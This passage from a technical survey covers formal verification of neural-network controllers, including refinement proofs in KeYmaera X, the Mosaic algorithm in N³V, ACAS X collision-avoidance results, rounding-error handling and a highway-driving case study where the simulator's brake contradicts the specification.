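Here u is the neuron's output. A larger network needs more such variables, but the construction is the same. It also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, as long as the formulas are allowed to contain those functions.

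The test can't block the program, because a network gives exactly one output for every input, so one guess always passes.

The mirror defines exactly what it means to replace the envelope by the network, so that a result about the network's inputs and outputs, obtained outside the prover KeYmaera X, becomes a result about a hybrid program. Nobody has to load the mirror into KeYmaera X or run it.

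### The query and the theorem

The solver receives the query `J ∧ ¬M`, with the network's output substituted for a⁺. It looks for a state inside the invariant in which the network does something the monitor rejects. The soundness theorem says what follows if there is no such state:

Suppose that `φ → [(ctrl; plant)*] ψ` is valid, J is an invariant of this loop and M is a correct monitor for ctrl. If a sound verifier reports that no input of the network g satisfies `J ∧ ¬M`, then `φ → [(mirror of g; plant)*] ψ` is valid.

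Teuber and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of cycles. If the network satisfies M everywhere in J, its mirror refines the envelope there. The sequence, transfer and loop axioms extend the refinement to the whole loop, because the network's loop also preserves J.

The solver can therefore ignore states outside the invariant J. In cruise control, for example, a car with p = 10 and v = −60 needs a distance of 18 but has only 10, so it will crash whatever the controller does. The monitor accepts only full braking in this state, so a check over all states would reject networks that brake less than fully there, even though they never reach it. Restricting the check to J avoids this. Any other formula that is true in all reachable states of the envelope's loop would also work, and a tighter one leaves the solver fewer states to examine.

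The query has no time horizon. The T in it is only the longest wait between two decisions. After retraining the network, an engineer sends the solver the same query with the new weights. The query is still hard to decide because its constraints are polynomial and standard network verifiers accept only linear ones.

### Where envelopes come from

Envelopes can come from the literature. For vertical collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and the invariant from an earlier verification of ACAS X, the successor system under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration. For a Zeppelin avoiding obstacles in turbulent wind, they adapted a published model written in a related logic for games and proved it safe again. They also mention CESAR, a tool that synthesises envelopes automatically.

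An envelope that is easy to prove safe may be awkward to evaluate. The ACAS X work has two formulas for the region in which an advisory is safe. One quantifies over time and other variables, which makes its meaning clear and the proof simpler. The other splits the region into cases and has no quantifiers, so an onboard computer can evaluate it quickly. The two formulas are equivalent only under some assumptions, such as certain constants not being negative. Transferring the safety proof from the first formula to the second therefore had to be done by hand and took more than 200 tactics.

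Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, cut this to 16. They treat a change to part of a hybrid program as a refinement to be proved, and KeYmaera X then extends the proof from the changed part to the whole program. Some of these refinements hold in every state, while others hold only after certain assignments or under certain assumptions. For the second kind, KeYmaera X derives what has to be true where the change occurs. The two ACAS X formulas are an example of the second kind.

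They also show how to add an auxiliary variable. Doing so can change a program's behavior even if nothing else in the program uses the variable. If `?x = 0; x := 1` is inside a loop, for example, the first pass sets x to 1, so the test fails on the second pass and discards the run.

Their other main example replaces event-triggered control with time-triggered control for the car that must stop before a wall. The wall is at position m, and the car is at x with velocity v. In the event-triggered model, the car may accelerate whenever x < m − v²/(2B). In the time-triggered model, the car can travel a further vT + ½AT² before the controller runs again, and its higher speed then increases the braking distance by A/B times that amount. The stricter test therefore subtracts another (A/B + 1)(vT + ½AT²) from the limit. The proof takes four refactoring steps: remove an unneeded branch, add a clock,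 tighten the test, and replace the event in the plant with the time limit. Every refactoring step has to be a refinement, so the method can't justify a change that gives the system new behaviour.

Plants can also be awkward to write as ordinary differential equations. Engineers often describe linked mechanical parts and electrical circuits with differential equations and algebraic constraints. For a pendulum with a rod of length l, the constraint is x² + y² = l². Differentiating it shows that the velocity must be tangent to the circle, a condition that the original equations only imply. *A Deductive Refinement Calculus for Differential-Algebraic Programs* (Hellwig, Qian and Platzer, 2026) gives axioms for proving that a system with such hidden conditions written out has the same motions as the original. Its refinement relation compares entire motions rather than end states, and it can be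 limited to chosen variables so that auxiliary quantities can be ignored. The calculus doesn't have a proof checker yet, so it doesn't yet extend what KeYmaera X can verify.

### Envelopes from numerical reachability tools

Control engineers have fast numerical tools that compute safe sets of states and actions, but these tools round their results and nobody has verified their code. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) use such a tool to find an envelope and then check it with the logic. The envelope E is a set of state-action pairs. Their main rule reduces safety for unlimited time to two conditions on a single sampling period. Starting from any pair in E, the plant must stay within the safe states throughout the period, and E must pair the state reached at the end with at least one action.

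To check these conditions, they enclose the motion in a polynomial with a proved error bound. This leaves questions about whether one set contains another. The sets are zonotopes, which consist of all points c + Gλ where c is a centre, G a matrix and every component of λ is between −1 and 1. General decision procedures for real arithmetic are far too slow for zonotopes of realistic size, but a witness makes the check easy. The zonotope with centre c and matrix G lies inside the one with centre b and matrix H if there are a matrix Γ and a vector β such that

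HΓ = G, b − c = Hβ, and the absolute values in each row of Γ and β together sum to at most 1.

In one dimension, the interval from −0.3 to 0.7 has c = 0.2 and G = 0.5, and the interval from −1 to 1 has b = 0 and H = 1. Then Γ = 0.5 and β = −0.2 are a witness, since |Γ| + |β| = 0.7 is less than 1. A numerical solver can find the witness, and KeYmaera X only has to check it. Because the solver rounds numbers, Hellwig and colleagues prove a version that allows a small error in the first equation but lowers the limit slightly below 1.

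The two examples are a point mass pushed by a force and a model of a jet engine. In both, containment was checked visually, from plots, so the final step of the proof is missing, although the witness rule could supply it. The point-mass model includes disturbances of up to 0.1 in both equations, but the proved error bounds grow by only about 0.000001 per second, so they can only describe the motion without disturbances.

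A zonotope envelope has flat faces, so membership in it can be written as a list of linear inequalities. Existing network verifiers can handle these more easily than the quadratic constraints of cruise control, but the list can be very long if the zonotope has many dimensions and generators.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem is about the mirror running with the plant model, so it applies to a physical car only as far as that model does. In the cruise control model, the car in front never changes speed and the chosen acceleration takes effect at once. If the car in front brakes, v′ = a is false and the proof no longer applies. This limitation comes from the chosen envelope, not from VerSAILLE. The Zeppelin envelope allows for turbulence, so a network that refines it would be safe in any wind within the modelled limits.

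Another assumption is that sensing is exact, because the mirror reads p and v themselves, not measurements of them. Suppose the true gap is 20 and v = −60, but the sensor reports a gap of 22. At 22, the monitor accepts any braking above about 31.5, so a verified network may output 40. After one cycle the true gap is 14.2 and the velocity is −56, but the car needs 15.7 to avoid the collision. To cover such errors, the model needs a separate variable for the measured gap, which may differ from p by a stated amount, and someone has to prove an envelope that uses only the measurement.

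A network trained on gaps up to 100 may behave badly at 150, so Teuber and colleagues allow the query to include bounds on the inputs. They justify this by adding a test to the end of the plant that discards every run in which a variable has left its range. The original safety proof still applies, since the test only removes runs. But a real car's gap can still exceed 100. The network is unverified there and could accelerate the car so much that it returns to a gap of 100 closing at more than 141, which is too fast to avoid a crash. The bounds are harmless if physics enforces them, as with a car's top speed. Otherwise something else has to keep the system in range or take over when it leaves.

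The guarantee also depends on a solver separate from KeYmaera X. KeYmaera X's kernel checks the proof about the envelope, but the solver answers the query about the network, and the theorem requires the solver to be sound. The mirror also computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Near the edge of the invariant, where the acceptable band shrinks towards a single value, even a small rounding error could put an action outside the band.

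## Deciding the condition on a trained network

The remaining step is to decide whether the network ever violates the monitor M inside the invariant J, written as the query `J ∧ ¬M`. This is decidable for a ReLU network, but six general-purpose solvers failed when Teuber and colleagues tried them on a cruise control network with 256 neurons. One ran out of memory, three had no answer after 12 hours, and two returned "unknown". Their own tool, N³V (also written NCubeV), found a violation in 87 seconds. It uses an algorithm called Mosaic, which passes most of the work to an existing network verifier.

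### The form that verifiers accept

A query to a standard network verifier consists of a list of linear conditions on the inputs and a list of unsafe output sets, each defined by its own linear conditions. The verifier searches for an input that meets all the input conditions and produces an output in at least one of the unsafe sets.

The cruise control query doesn't have this form. It contains squares and products, such as (v + Ta⁺)² and a⁺p, and its logical structure is different too. Negating the monitor gives

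a⁺ ≠ B ∧ (a⁺ ≠ 0 ∨ ¬C₀) ∧ (a⁺ < −A ∨ a⁺ > B ∨ ¬C₁⁺)

Multiplying out the brackets produces six alternatives. Each splits further, because "≠" means "less than or greater than" and C₁⁺ can fail in several ways. Conditions on the state and the action are also mixed together. For cruise control, the expansion has up to 2,400 combinations. A computer can still handle that many, but the number grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

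Benchmark designers sometimes get around the format by changing the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark whose permitted outputs depend on the inputs. Its designers added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer, so that a condition on the outputs could refer to both. This works for linear relations, but a polynomial relation would need layers that multiply, which many verifiers don't support.

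### How Mosaic works

Mosaic first brackets every nonlinear condition between linear ones. For example, the invariant contains the condition 2Bp ≥ v², with B = 100. If w = −v is the speed at which the gap closes, between 0 and 100, the condition becomes p ≥ w²/200. A parabola lies above its tangents, so this implies, for example, p ≥ 0, p ≥ 0.5w − 12.5 and p ≥ w − 50. Conversely, the condition holds if p is at least 12.5 when w ≤ 50 and at least 50 when w > 50. Mosaic adds such linear conditions to the query as implications and keeps the original condition, so the set of solutions stays the same. It uses one approximation for the whole query because, if each part had its own, neighbouring parts would overlap along the curve and the verifier would examine the overlap twice.

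Mosaic next divides up the input space. A SAT solver, which handles pure and/or logic, treats each atomic condition as either true or false and looks for an assignment that makes the query true. An SMT solver, which combines such logic with arithmetic, rejects assignments that no real numbers can satisfy, such as p < 1 together with p > 2. When an assignment is consistent, Mosaic fixes its linear conditions on the inputs, which define an input region with flat sides. It then collects all the ways an output can be unsafe for inputs in that region, which gives a query in standard form. Mosaic repeats this until it has covered the whole query. The regions are compared to tiles because they never overlap.

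Grouping unsafe output sets by input region suits nnenum, the verifier inside N³V. Given an input region, nnenum computes all the outputs that the network can produce from it and compares them with the unsafe sets. Computing the outputs is the slow step, and nnenum would repeat it ten times if a region's ten unsafe sets arrived as separate queries. For cruise control, Mosaic produces 20 queries with up to ten unsafe sets each.

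Mosaic leaves the nonlinear conditions out of the queries it sends to nnenum. Dropping conditions can only add solutions, so nnenum still finds every real violation, but it also finds spurious ones. For instance, a car with p = 1 and w = 20 satisfies the three tangent conditions above, but the invariant requires p ≥ 2, so the network's behaviour there is irrelevant.

The last step removes the spurious violations. Every counterexample lies in one of the network's affine pieces, called a counterexample region, where a⁺ = αp + βv + γ. Mosaic substitutes this affine function into the full nonlinear query and gives the result to an SMT solver. The only unknowns left are p and v, however many neurons the network has. Suppose a region covers gaps up to 1.5 and closing speeds from 18 to 20. The smallest value of w²/200 there is 1.62, so none of these states is inside the invariant and Mosaic discards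 the region. Any solution the solver does find is an actual state in which the network breaks the rule.

On the 256-neuron network, Mosaic discarded 1,889 regions in this way and finished in 87 seconds. Without the linear approximations, it had to discard 5,658 regions and took 228 seconds. Runs with finer approximations took 300 and 139 seconds. Finer approximations follow the curves more closely but also cut the input space into more pieces.

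### Soundness, completeness and cost

Mosaic is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks with bounded inputs and outputs, meaning it reports a violation exactly when one exists. A real violation satisfies the original query, so it also satisfies one of the weaker linear queries. In that case, nnenum returns a region containing the violation, and the SMT solver confirms it. Conversely, Mosaic reports a violation only after the SMT solver has found one using the full conditions and the network's exact behaviour in that region.

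This argument assumes that the SMT solver always finishes. Some procedures always finish on polynomial conditions, but they can take extremely long. When Teuber and colleagues analysed a network that steers a Zeppelin, they stopped each solver call after four seconds. They obtained a complete list of potentially unsafe regions, of which N³V confirmed 72.

The worst-case running time for M atomic conditions, N neurons and I inputs is

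O(2^(M + N + 2^I)), compared with O(2^(M + 2^(N + I)))

for encoding the whole network in real arithmetic and using the same kind of exact procedure. Exact reasoning about polynomials takes doubly exponential time in the number of variables, and Mosaic applies it only to the inputs. With 270 neurons and three inputs, and ignoring constants, the exponent falls from M + 2²⁷³ to M + 278. The cost is still exponential in the number of neurons, although most on-off patterns never occur in practice.

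### The collision avoidance networks

Teuber and colleagues' largest experiment concerned networks for vertical collision avoidance. There is one network for each previous advisory, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Each network scores nine possible advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute", and the system issues the highest-scoring one. A collision here means a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

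The analysis covers intruders in level flight, relative heights up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of the own aircraft up to 100 feet per second, and times to a possible collision of 6 to 40 seconds. The queries contain up to 112 atomic conditions, some of which identify the highest score. Nine scores can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so Teuber and colleagues added a condition that identifies only the top one.

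| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions | Linear queries | Combinations (upper bound) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none | 1,700 | 118 million |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none | 1,800 | 89 million |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 12,500 | 451 billion |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 13,100 | 374 billion |
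| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 18,600 | 9.1 trillion |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 21,800 | 18.2 trillion |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 19,000 | 39.0 trillion |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 18,600 | 19.4 trillion |

The last column counts the combinations of linear conditions that the and/or structure allows. This is an upper bound on what naive expansion could produce, and nobody ran that expansion. Most of the combinations are arithmetically impossible. In the largest case, about 66,700 of the 39 trillion pass the arithmetic check, and grouping them by input region leaves 19,000 queries. Nearly all of the reduction therefore comes from discarding impossible combinations early, and grouping reduces the count by a further factor of 3.5.

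An incomplete check can report spurious counterexamples. The linear approximation alone produced counterexamples for the "do not climb" network, and only the exact check showed that all of them were spurious.

The six unsafe networks have real failures. In one scenario, the aircraft has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network then reverses the advisory to a descent. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. N³V took between 2 and 83 minutes to find the first violation for each network. Most of the running time went into finding all the others.

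The two positive results don't cover the advisory "clear of conflict", which the ACAS X verification that supplied the envelope also excluded. A network that wrongly gave this advisory just before a collision would still pass. The results also don't make the combined system safe, because if the "do not climb" network advises a climb, another network makes the next decision, and it may be one of the six unsafe ones. The results hold only for intruders in level flight. Teuber and colleagues also ran a partial search with climbing and descending intruders, assuming that advised vertical speeds are relative to the intruder's, and found collisions for both networks. In one, the "do not climb" network advises a climb that ends in a near mid-air collision.

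### How far verifiers scale in 2026

Teuber and colleagues verified networks with up to 270 neurons in 2024. They compared this with about 100 neurons in other work on properties of a network's entire input space and about 30 in related work on safety over unlimited time.

General network verifiers handle far larger networks. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. But each of the classifier's queries covers only small changes to one image, so most neurons stay on or stay off throughout, and the verifier has few cases to distinguish. A refinement query covers every state in the invariant, so many more neurons can switch. Parameter counts from image benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how large a controller one could check.

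Support for nonlinear queries is more relevant, and it has changed recently. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues had to build their own tool for such queries. The standard query format, VNN-LIB, gained nonlinear operations with version 2.0 in 2026. That year's competition included a nonlinear adaptive cruise control benchmark with one network, 50 queries and a time limit averaging about 100 seconds per query. Fewer than half of the participants voted to put it in the main track, but the two highest-ranked tools, alpha-beta-CROWN and vibecheck, entered all the benchmarks, including this one.

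alpha-beta-CROWN works quite differently from Mosaic. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains, the user writes the whole condition, polynomials included, as a function F that must be positive everywhere in a box. The tool computes a linear lower bound for F on the box. If the bound isn't positive, it splits the box and tries again on the parts, processing tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor.

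This should work well wherever the network satisfies the condition with some margin. In cruise control, the margin disappears at the edge of the invariant, where the monitor accepts only full braking. If F measures the margin, boxes that touch the edge fail however small they are. An engineer would have to leave out a thin strip along the edge or check it with an exact solver, as Mosaic does.

Mosaic could also benefit from a faster verifier than nnenum, which placed sixth of seven in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleventh of thirteen in 2026, when it entered 12 of 30 benchmarks. These rankings partly reflect how many benchmarks a tool enters. Replacing nnenum isn't simple, because Mosaic needs all the counterexample regions, since the first few may be spurious, but a verifier normally stops at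 the first counterexample. Teuber and colleagues give a procedure that calls such a verifier repeatedly, excluding the regions already found, but with tens of thousands of regions this could take very many calls.

### Using the counterexample regions

A complete list of counterexample regions shows where the network fails and how much of the input space is affected. About 3% of the inputs to the 256-neuron cruise control network led to unsafe actions. Teuber and colleagues trained it further, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the counterexample regions. After two rounds, the only violations left were at gaps of at most 0.08 with relative velocities between −2 and 0.1. N³V proved the network safe everywhere else in 124 seconds, and a simple emergency brake can take over in the remaining region.

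The list can also expose a flaw in the training. The Zeppelin controller flew for 30,000 time steps in random wind without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the controller's input space. Teuber and colleagues had drawn the gusts uniformly at random, which hardly ever produces the dangerous sequences.

Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so it can cause new violations far from the old ones, and the whole check has to run again. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that changes only selected parts of a controller. The method applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and use one fixed action in each. The paper's example controllers consist of Boolean lookup tables, which can be trained by gradient descent like an ordinary network.

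The method, ReachECO, computes which states the controller can reach, one step at a time. If the current action from a set of states leads to an unsafe state, it searches for other actions that avoid this. If there are none, the mistake happened earlier, so it goes back a step and looks for an alternative there, and each step back requires looking one step further ahead. A constraint solver then chooses one action per cell so that all the repairs work together, and the method resumes the reachability computation from the earliest step that the changes affect. For cruise control, the set of reachable states eventually stopped growing, which proves safety for unlimited time.

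An invariant makes this search much faster. For gaps up to 30, ReachECO took 163 seconds on average when it was given only the definition of a collision and did not learn during the search which states make a collision unavoidable. It took 3 seconds when Kresse and colleagues also gave it the exact set of those states. With that set, the search never has to look more than one step ahead. A refinement check has the same advantage, because anyone who has proved an envelope already has an invariant.

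Kresse and colleagues also built two repair methods around NCubeV, for ReLU networks and gaps up to 100. One fine-tuned the network on the counterexample regions until NCubeV found no more violations. It succeeded for all five networks but took 1,760 seconds on average and changed about 48% of the actions. ReachECO repaired and verified its lookup-table controllers in about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the actions.

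The other method used REASSURE, a tool that adds a small patch network for each unsafe region. It changed only 1.2% of the actions, but NCubeV doesn't support the architecture of the patched network, so the result could not be certified. These figures don't isolate the effect of the repair method, because the lookup-table controllers and the ReLU networks were different controllers, and the ReLU network that REASSURE patched was safer to begin with. The results still suggest that a repair is useful only if the verifier can still analyze the repaired controller.

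### Rounding errors

Neither Mosaic nor the safety theorem accounts for rounding, which has also caused problems in the verification competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers recompute the output in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the software does the calculation.

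A controller's specification can include the size of the rounding error. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) adds an unknown error ε of at most δ to the network's output and requires the monitor to accept the result for every such ε. This adds only one variable to the query, so N³V can still answer it.

The car on a line shows the effect. With T = 0.5 and the network v = −p, the condition becomes

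p + 0.5(−p + ε) = 0.5(p + ε) > 0.

This fails for some ε when p ≤ δ, so the network is safe in real arithmetic but not with rounding. Adding the constant δ to the output, so that v = δ − p, fixes this. The left side is then 0.5(p + δ + ε), which is at least p/2 and therefore positive.

The fix works because the car may drive away from zero. If it could only stand still or drive towards zero, no network would pass, because at a small enough p even v = 0 could turn into a slight movement across zero. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert therefore check the envelope before the network. They call an envelope robust if there is always a permitted action that keeps the system safe whatever errors occur within the bound. They define robustness as a game in which one player chooses the actions and an opponent chooses the errors and the behaviour of the plant.

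The 2024 cruise control envelope is not robust because it leaves no margin at the edge of its invariant. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope, proved it safe and robust in KeYmaera X, and verified a network against it, allowing output errors of up to 1.0 on a scale where full braking is 100. The check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes when no errors were allowed. The tool Daisy then generated code for the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, and guaranteed that the output stays within the error bound.

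They also rechecked the "do not climb" and "do not descend" networks. Because these networks choose between separate advisories, any rounding error changes the choice for some inputs near the boundary, so the query has to establish that both choices are acceptable there. Both networks passed, in 27 and 19 minutes, compared with 19 and 16 in real arithmetic. The fixed-point code needed 42 bits if all numbers had the same precision.

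The bound δ can cover rounding error, actuator error, or both. If rounding in the generated code uses the whole bound, none is left for brakes that deliver slightly less force than commanded, so an engineer has to divide the bound between the two. Daisy's guarantee is for fixed-point code, so a network that runs in floating-point arithmetic needs an error bound from another source.

### Trusting the solver

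If N³V reports a violation, anyone can check it by running the network on the state and evaluating the monitor. A report that there are no violations is much harder to check, because it depends on a SAT solver, an SMT solver, nnenum, the code for the linear approximations and the code that connects them. nnenum also uses a linear programming library that normally computes in floating-point arithmetic. A bug or rounding error in any of these could make N³V miss a region, and the safety theorem would then rest on a false premise.

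Competitions catch some of these errors. A tool loses 150 points for an incorrect answer and earns 10 for a correct one. When two tools disagree, the organisers look for a valid counterexample, so a wrong claim that a property holds comes to light only if some tool finds one. The basis for trust also varies among the 2026 entrants. SobolBox sometimes concludes from samples that a property holds, and its description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The second-placed tool, vibecheck, was created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Its score is good evidence that it is usually right, but the safety theorem depends on it being right about one particular network.

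A verifier could instead supply a certificate that a small program can check. Such certificates always exist for linear conditions. Suppose a verifier reports that the network v = −p never leaves the envelope for T = 0.5. A violation would need p > 0, v = −p and p + 0.5v ≤ 0. Substituting v turns the last condition into 0.5p ≤ 0, but multiplying p > 0 by 0.5 gives 0.5p > 0, a contradiction. The multiplier 0.5 is the certificate, and checking it takes only a little exact arithmetic. For a larger ReLU network, the verifier splits the problem by which neurons are on until every case is linear, and provides multipliers for each case.

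Researchers have begun to build such tools. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz on network verification that produces proofs. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a system that represents networks inside the proof assistant Lean and checks certificates against that representation. It models 32-bit floating-point arithmetic explicitly. In one experiment, the system took about 0.03 milliseconds per image to check that small changes don't alter the output of a digit classifier. The classifier is a single linear layer with 64 inputs and 10 outputs, so it has no neurons to split on.

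A certificate for Mosaic would also have to show that the tiles cover the whole query, that the linear approximations are valid, and that every discarded region is spurious. Showing that a region is spurious involves polynomials, and certificates are harder to find for polynomial conditions than for linear ones.

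## A highway driving controller and the gap between model and simulator

The formal methods conference ABZ set a case study for 2025 about an autonomous car that must not collide with other cars on a highway. The organisers supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and several trained agents. Prebet and colleagues proved a control envelope safe, derived a monitor from it and checked neural networks against the monitor. They found thousands of situations in which the networks crash the car. They also found that the simulator's brake doesn't work as the specification describes, so their proof doesn't apply to the supplied agents.

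### Two cars on one lane

The model has a single lane with the controlled car and one other car, which may be ahead or behind. Both have length L and a speed between 0 and a limit V. The other car can change its acceleration at any moment. The controlled car runs its controller at least once every T seconds, and its braking power may vary. The model only assumes that it can always brake with at least b_min, which may be less than b_max, the strongest braking of any car. The control loop is

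`(other; (own ∪ ?(t < t_e + T)); correct; move)*`

`other` picks the other car's acceleration, `own` is the controlled car's controller, and t_e is the time `own` last ran. The choice allows the loop to skip `own` if fewer than T seconds have passed since then, so the other car can react several times between runs of `own`. `move` contains the differential equations, which apply only while both speeds stay between 0 and V. If a car braked to a standstill and kept its negative acceleration, no more time could pass in the model. `correct` prevents this by setting that car's acceleration to zero.

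The envelope's controller may pick any acceleration that meets a safety condition. If its choice fails the condition, a fallback replaces it: the car brakes with at least b_min if it is behind the other car, and accelerates if it is ahead. The two cases are symmetric because, to an observer travelling at speed V, both cars move backwards and accelerating looks like braking.

### A safe distance for each action

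The networks in the study drive behind another car. Let v be the controlled car's speed, w the speed of the car in front, and d the distance between the same point on each car, so that they touch when d = L. If the car in front brakes as hard as possible, it stops after w²/(2b_max). The controlled car may have to keep its chosen acceleration a for T seconds before it can start an emergency stop. Rearranged slightly, the safety condition is

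d + w²/(2b_max) > L + vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b_min)

The right side adds the car's length, the distance it covers during the cycle and its braking distance from the new speed. If the car brakes with b_min or more, the right side is L + v²/(2b_min). The formula uses b_min even when the car is braking harder, because the brakes may weaken later. A car that brakes more gently than b_min but stops within the cycle needs L + v²/(2|a|).

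Suppose the controlled car travels at v = 30 metres per second and the car in front at w = 20, with L = 5 metres and T = 1 second, and both cars accelerate and brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car in front needs 40 metres to stop. The controlled car needs 90 metres if it brakes at once, 120 if it first keeps its speed for a second, and 155 if it first accelerates for a second. It may therefore brake at any distance above 55 metres, idle above 85 and accelerate above 120. At 55 metres or less, no action can rule out a collision, so the invariant excludes those states. If the controlled car's brakes were worn and guaranteed only 3 metres per second squared, the limit of 55 metres would rise to 115.

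A natural candidate for the safe distance in the specification is a published formula called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues use it in a shield for the same case study. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can until it reacts. In the example, it gives 115 metres between bumpers, or 120 including the car's length, which equals the limit for accelerating. The envelope is more permissive because it depends on the acceleration the controller chose.

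Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that the envelope prevents collisions on trips of any length. The proof covers all values of the constants that satisfy the model's basic assumptions, such as b_min ≤ b_max.

### What the refinement lemma proves

The envelope chooses an acceleration, which can be any real number in a range. The networks have three outputs, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the largest decides whether the car brakes, idles or accelerates. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second, guarded controller with three outputs:

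1. Give y₁, y₂ and y₃ arbitrary values.
2. Choose an acceleration that fits the largest output: braking between b_min and b_max, zero, or accelerating.
3. Discard the run unless this acceleration is an allowed fallback or meets the safety condition.

Their lemma compares the control loop containing this controller with the loop containing the original envelope:

`model(guarded) ≤ (y₁ := *; y₂ := *; y₃ := *; model(envelope))`

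The original envelope never changes the three outputs, so the right side needs the extra assignments. One set of assignments before the loop is enough, because this kind of refinement compares only the final states of runs.

The lemma does not involve a trained network. Step 1 allows every possible output, and step 3 removes the dangerous choices. If a real network's largest output is "accelerate" when the car in the example is 60 metres behind the other, the real car accelerates, even though the guarded controller has no run that does this. So the lemma carries the safety proof over to an envelope in the right format, but the network still has to be compared with that envelope.

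For this comparison, ModelPlex derives a monitor from the guarded controller, and a network has to satisfy it in every state where the invariant holds. The monitor also includes accelerations and clock times, which the network neither reads nor sets. Prebet and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, the monitor is equivalent to a simpler condition on the network's inputs and outputs. In the example, this condition requires the network to choose "brake" between 55 and 85 metres and forbids it from choosing "accelerate" up to 120 metres.

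One assumption is that the surrounding software translates the outputs into the right accelerations. This was false for the agents supplied with the case study.

### A brake that can accelerate the car

According to the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the supplied agents' configuration, it instead lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate low-level controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is driving at 10 metres per second and the target is 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15, and the car accelerates. Conversely, Prebet and colleagues point out in a talk on the study that "faster" can slow the car when the target is below its current speed.

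The safety proof relies on braking as the fallback, so it doesn't cover these agents, however well they drive. A proof for them would need a model with the target speed as an extra variable and the low-level controller as part of the plant. It would also need a new fallback, since in the example the first "brake" command makes the car speed up and only a second one would slow it down.

Prebet and colleagues kept their model, changed the simulator's configuration so that the network sets the acceleration directly, and then trained new networks. This configuration is still easy to get wrong, because highway-env expects the range of accelerations as a pair of numbers but also accepts a longer list and uses only the first two entries. A user who entered −5, 0, 5 would get a range of −5 to 0, and the car couldn't accelerate.

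### The two networks

NCubeV found violations in both of the networks that they checked:

| | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden layers | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 2 layers of 16 neurons |
| Cars covered by the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes in the default setting | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes in the braking setting | 3,593 | 8,713 |

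Prebet and colleagues counted crashes in simulations that started from a representative input for each counterexample region. In the default setting, the car in front follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which comes from research on traffic jams and rarely produces hard braking. In the braking setting, the car in front makes an emergency stop and the controlled car can brake only with b_min.

The first network had no crashes in 1,000 default runs, but it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car in front made an emergency stop. Braking could have prevented all 538 crashes that the counterexamples produced in the default setting. Prebet and colleagues attribute the failures to the training, in which the car in front rarely braked hard, the network always had full braking power, and runs started from a narrow range of situations.

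They changed all three for the second network. At least 80% of the training runs started inside the invariant, and in each control round a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop. They also set b_min and b_max to the same value, 5, which made the task easier. The second network was made smaller to speed up verification, and it had no crashes in 1,000 runs of the braking setting.

Yet the table shows more crashes for the second network. Each simulation started in a region where the verifier had already found a violation, and a tiny region counts as much as a large one, so the counts don't measure how often each network crashes. The two checks also covered different traffic. With more than two cars, the second check assumed that each car further ahead was faster than the one behind it, so that the car directly in front would never have to brake for the others. The counts do show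 that the second network can still crash.

Prebet and colleagues also tested two ways of using the first network safely. One, a runtime monitor, replaces each rejected action with braking. The other, a shield, picks the action that the network ranks highest among those the monitor accepts. Neither version crashed in 1,000 runs of either setting, as long as the runs started inside the invariant. On the simulator's reward scale, the results were:

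| Setting | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Braking | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

In the default setting, the shield kept the network's full reward, while the monitor reduced it by about 5%. The shield sometimes idled, which the monitored network never did.

### Where the simulator departs from the model

The model may allow more behavior than the simulator does, or less. It allows more when, for example, its front car may brake hard at any time but the simulator's rarely does. The safety proof still applies in this case, but the mismatch harms training, as it did with the Zeppelin's wind gusts.

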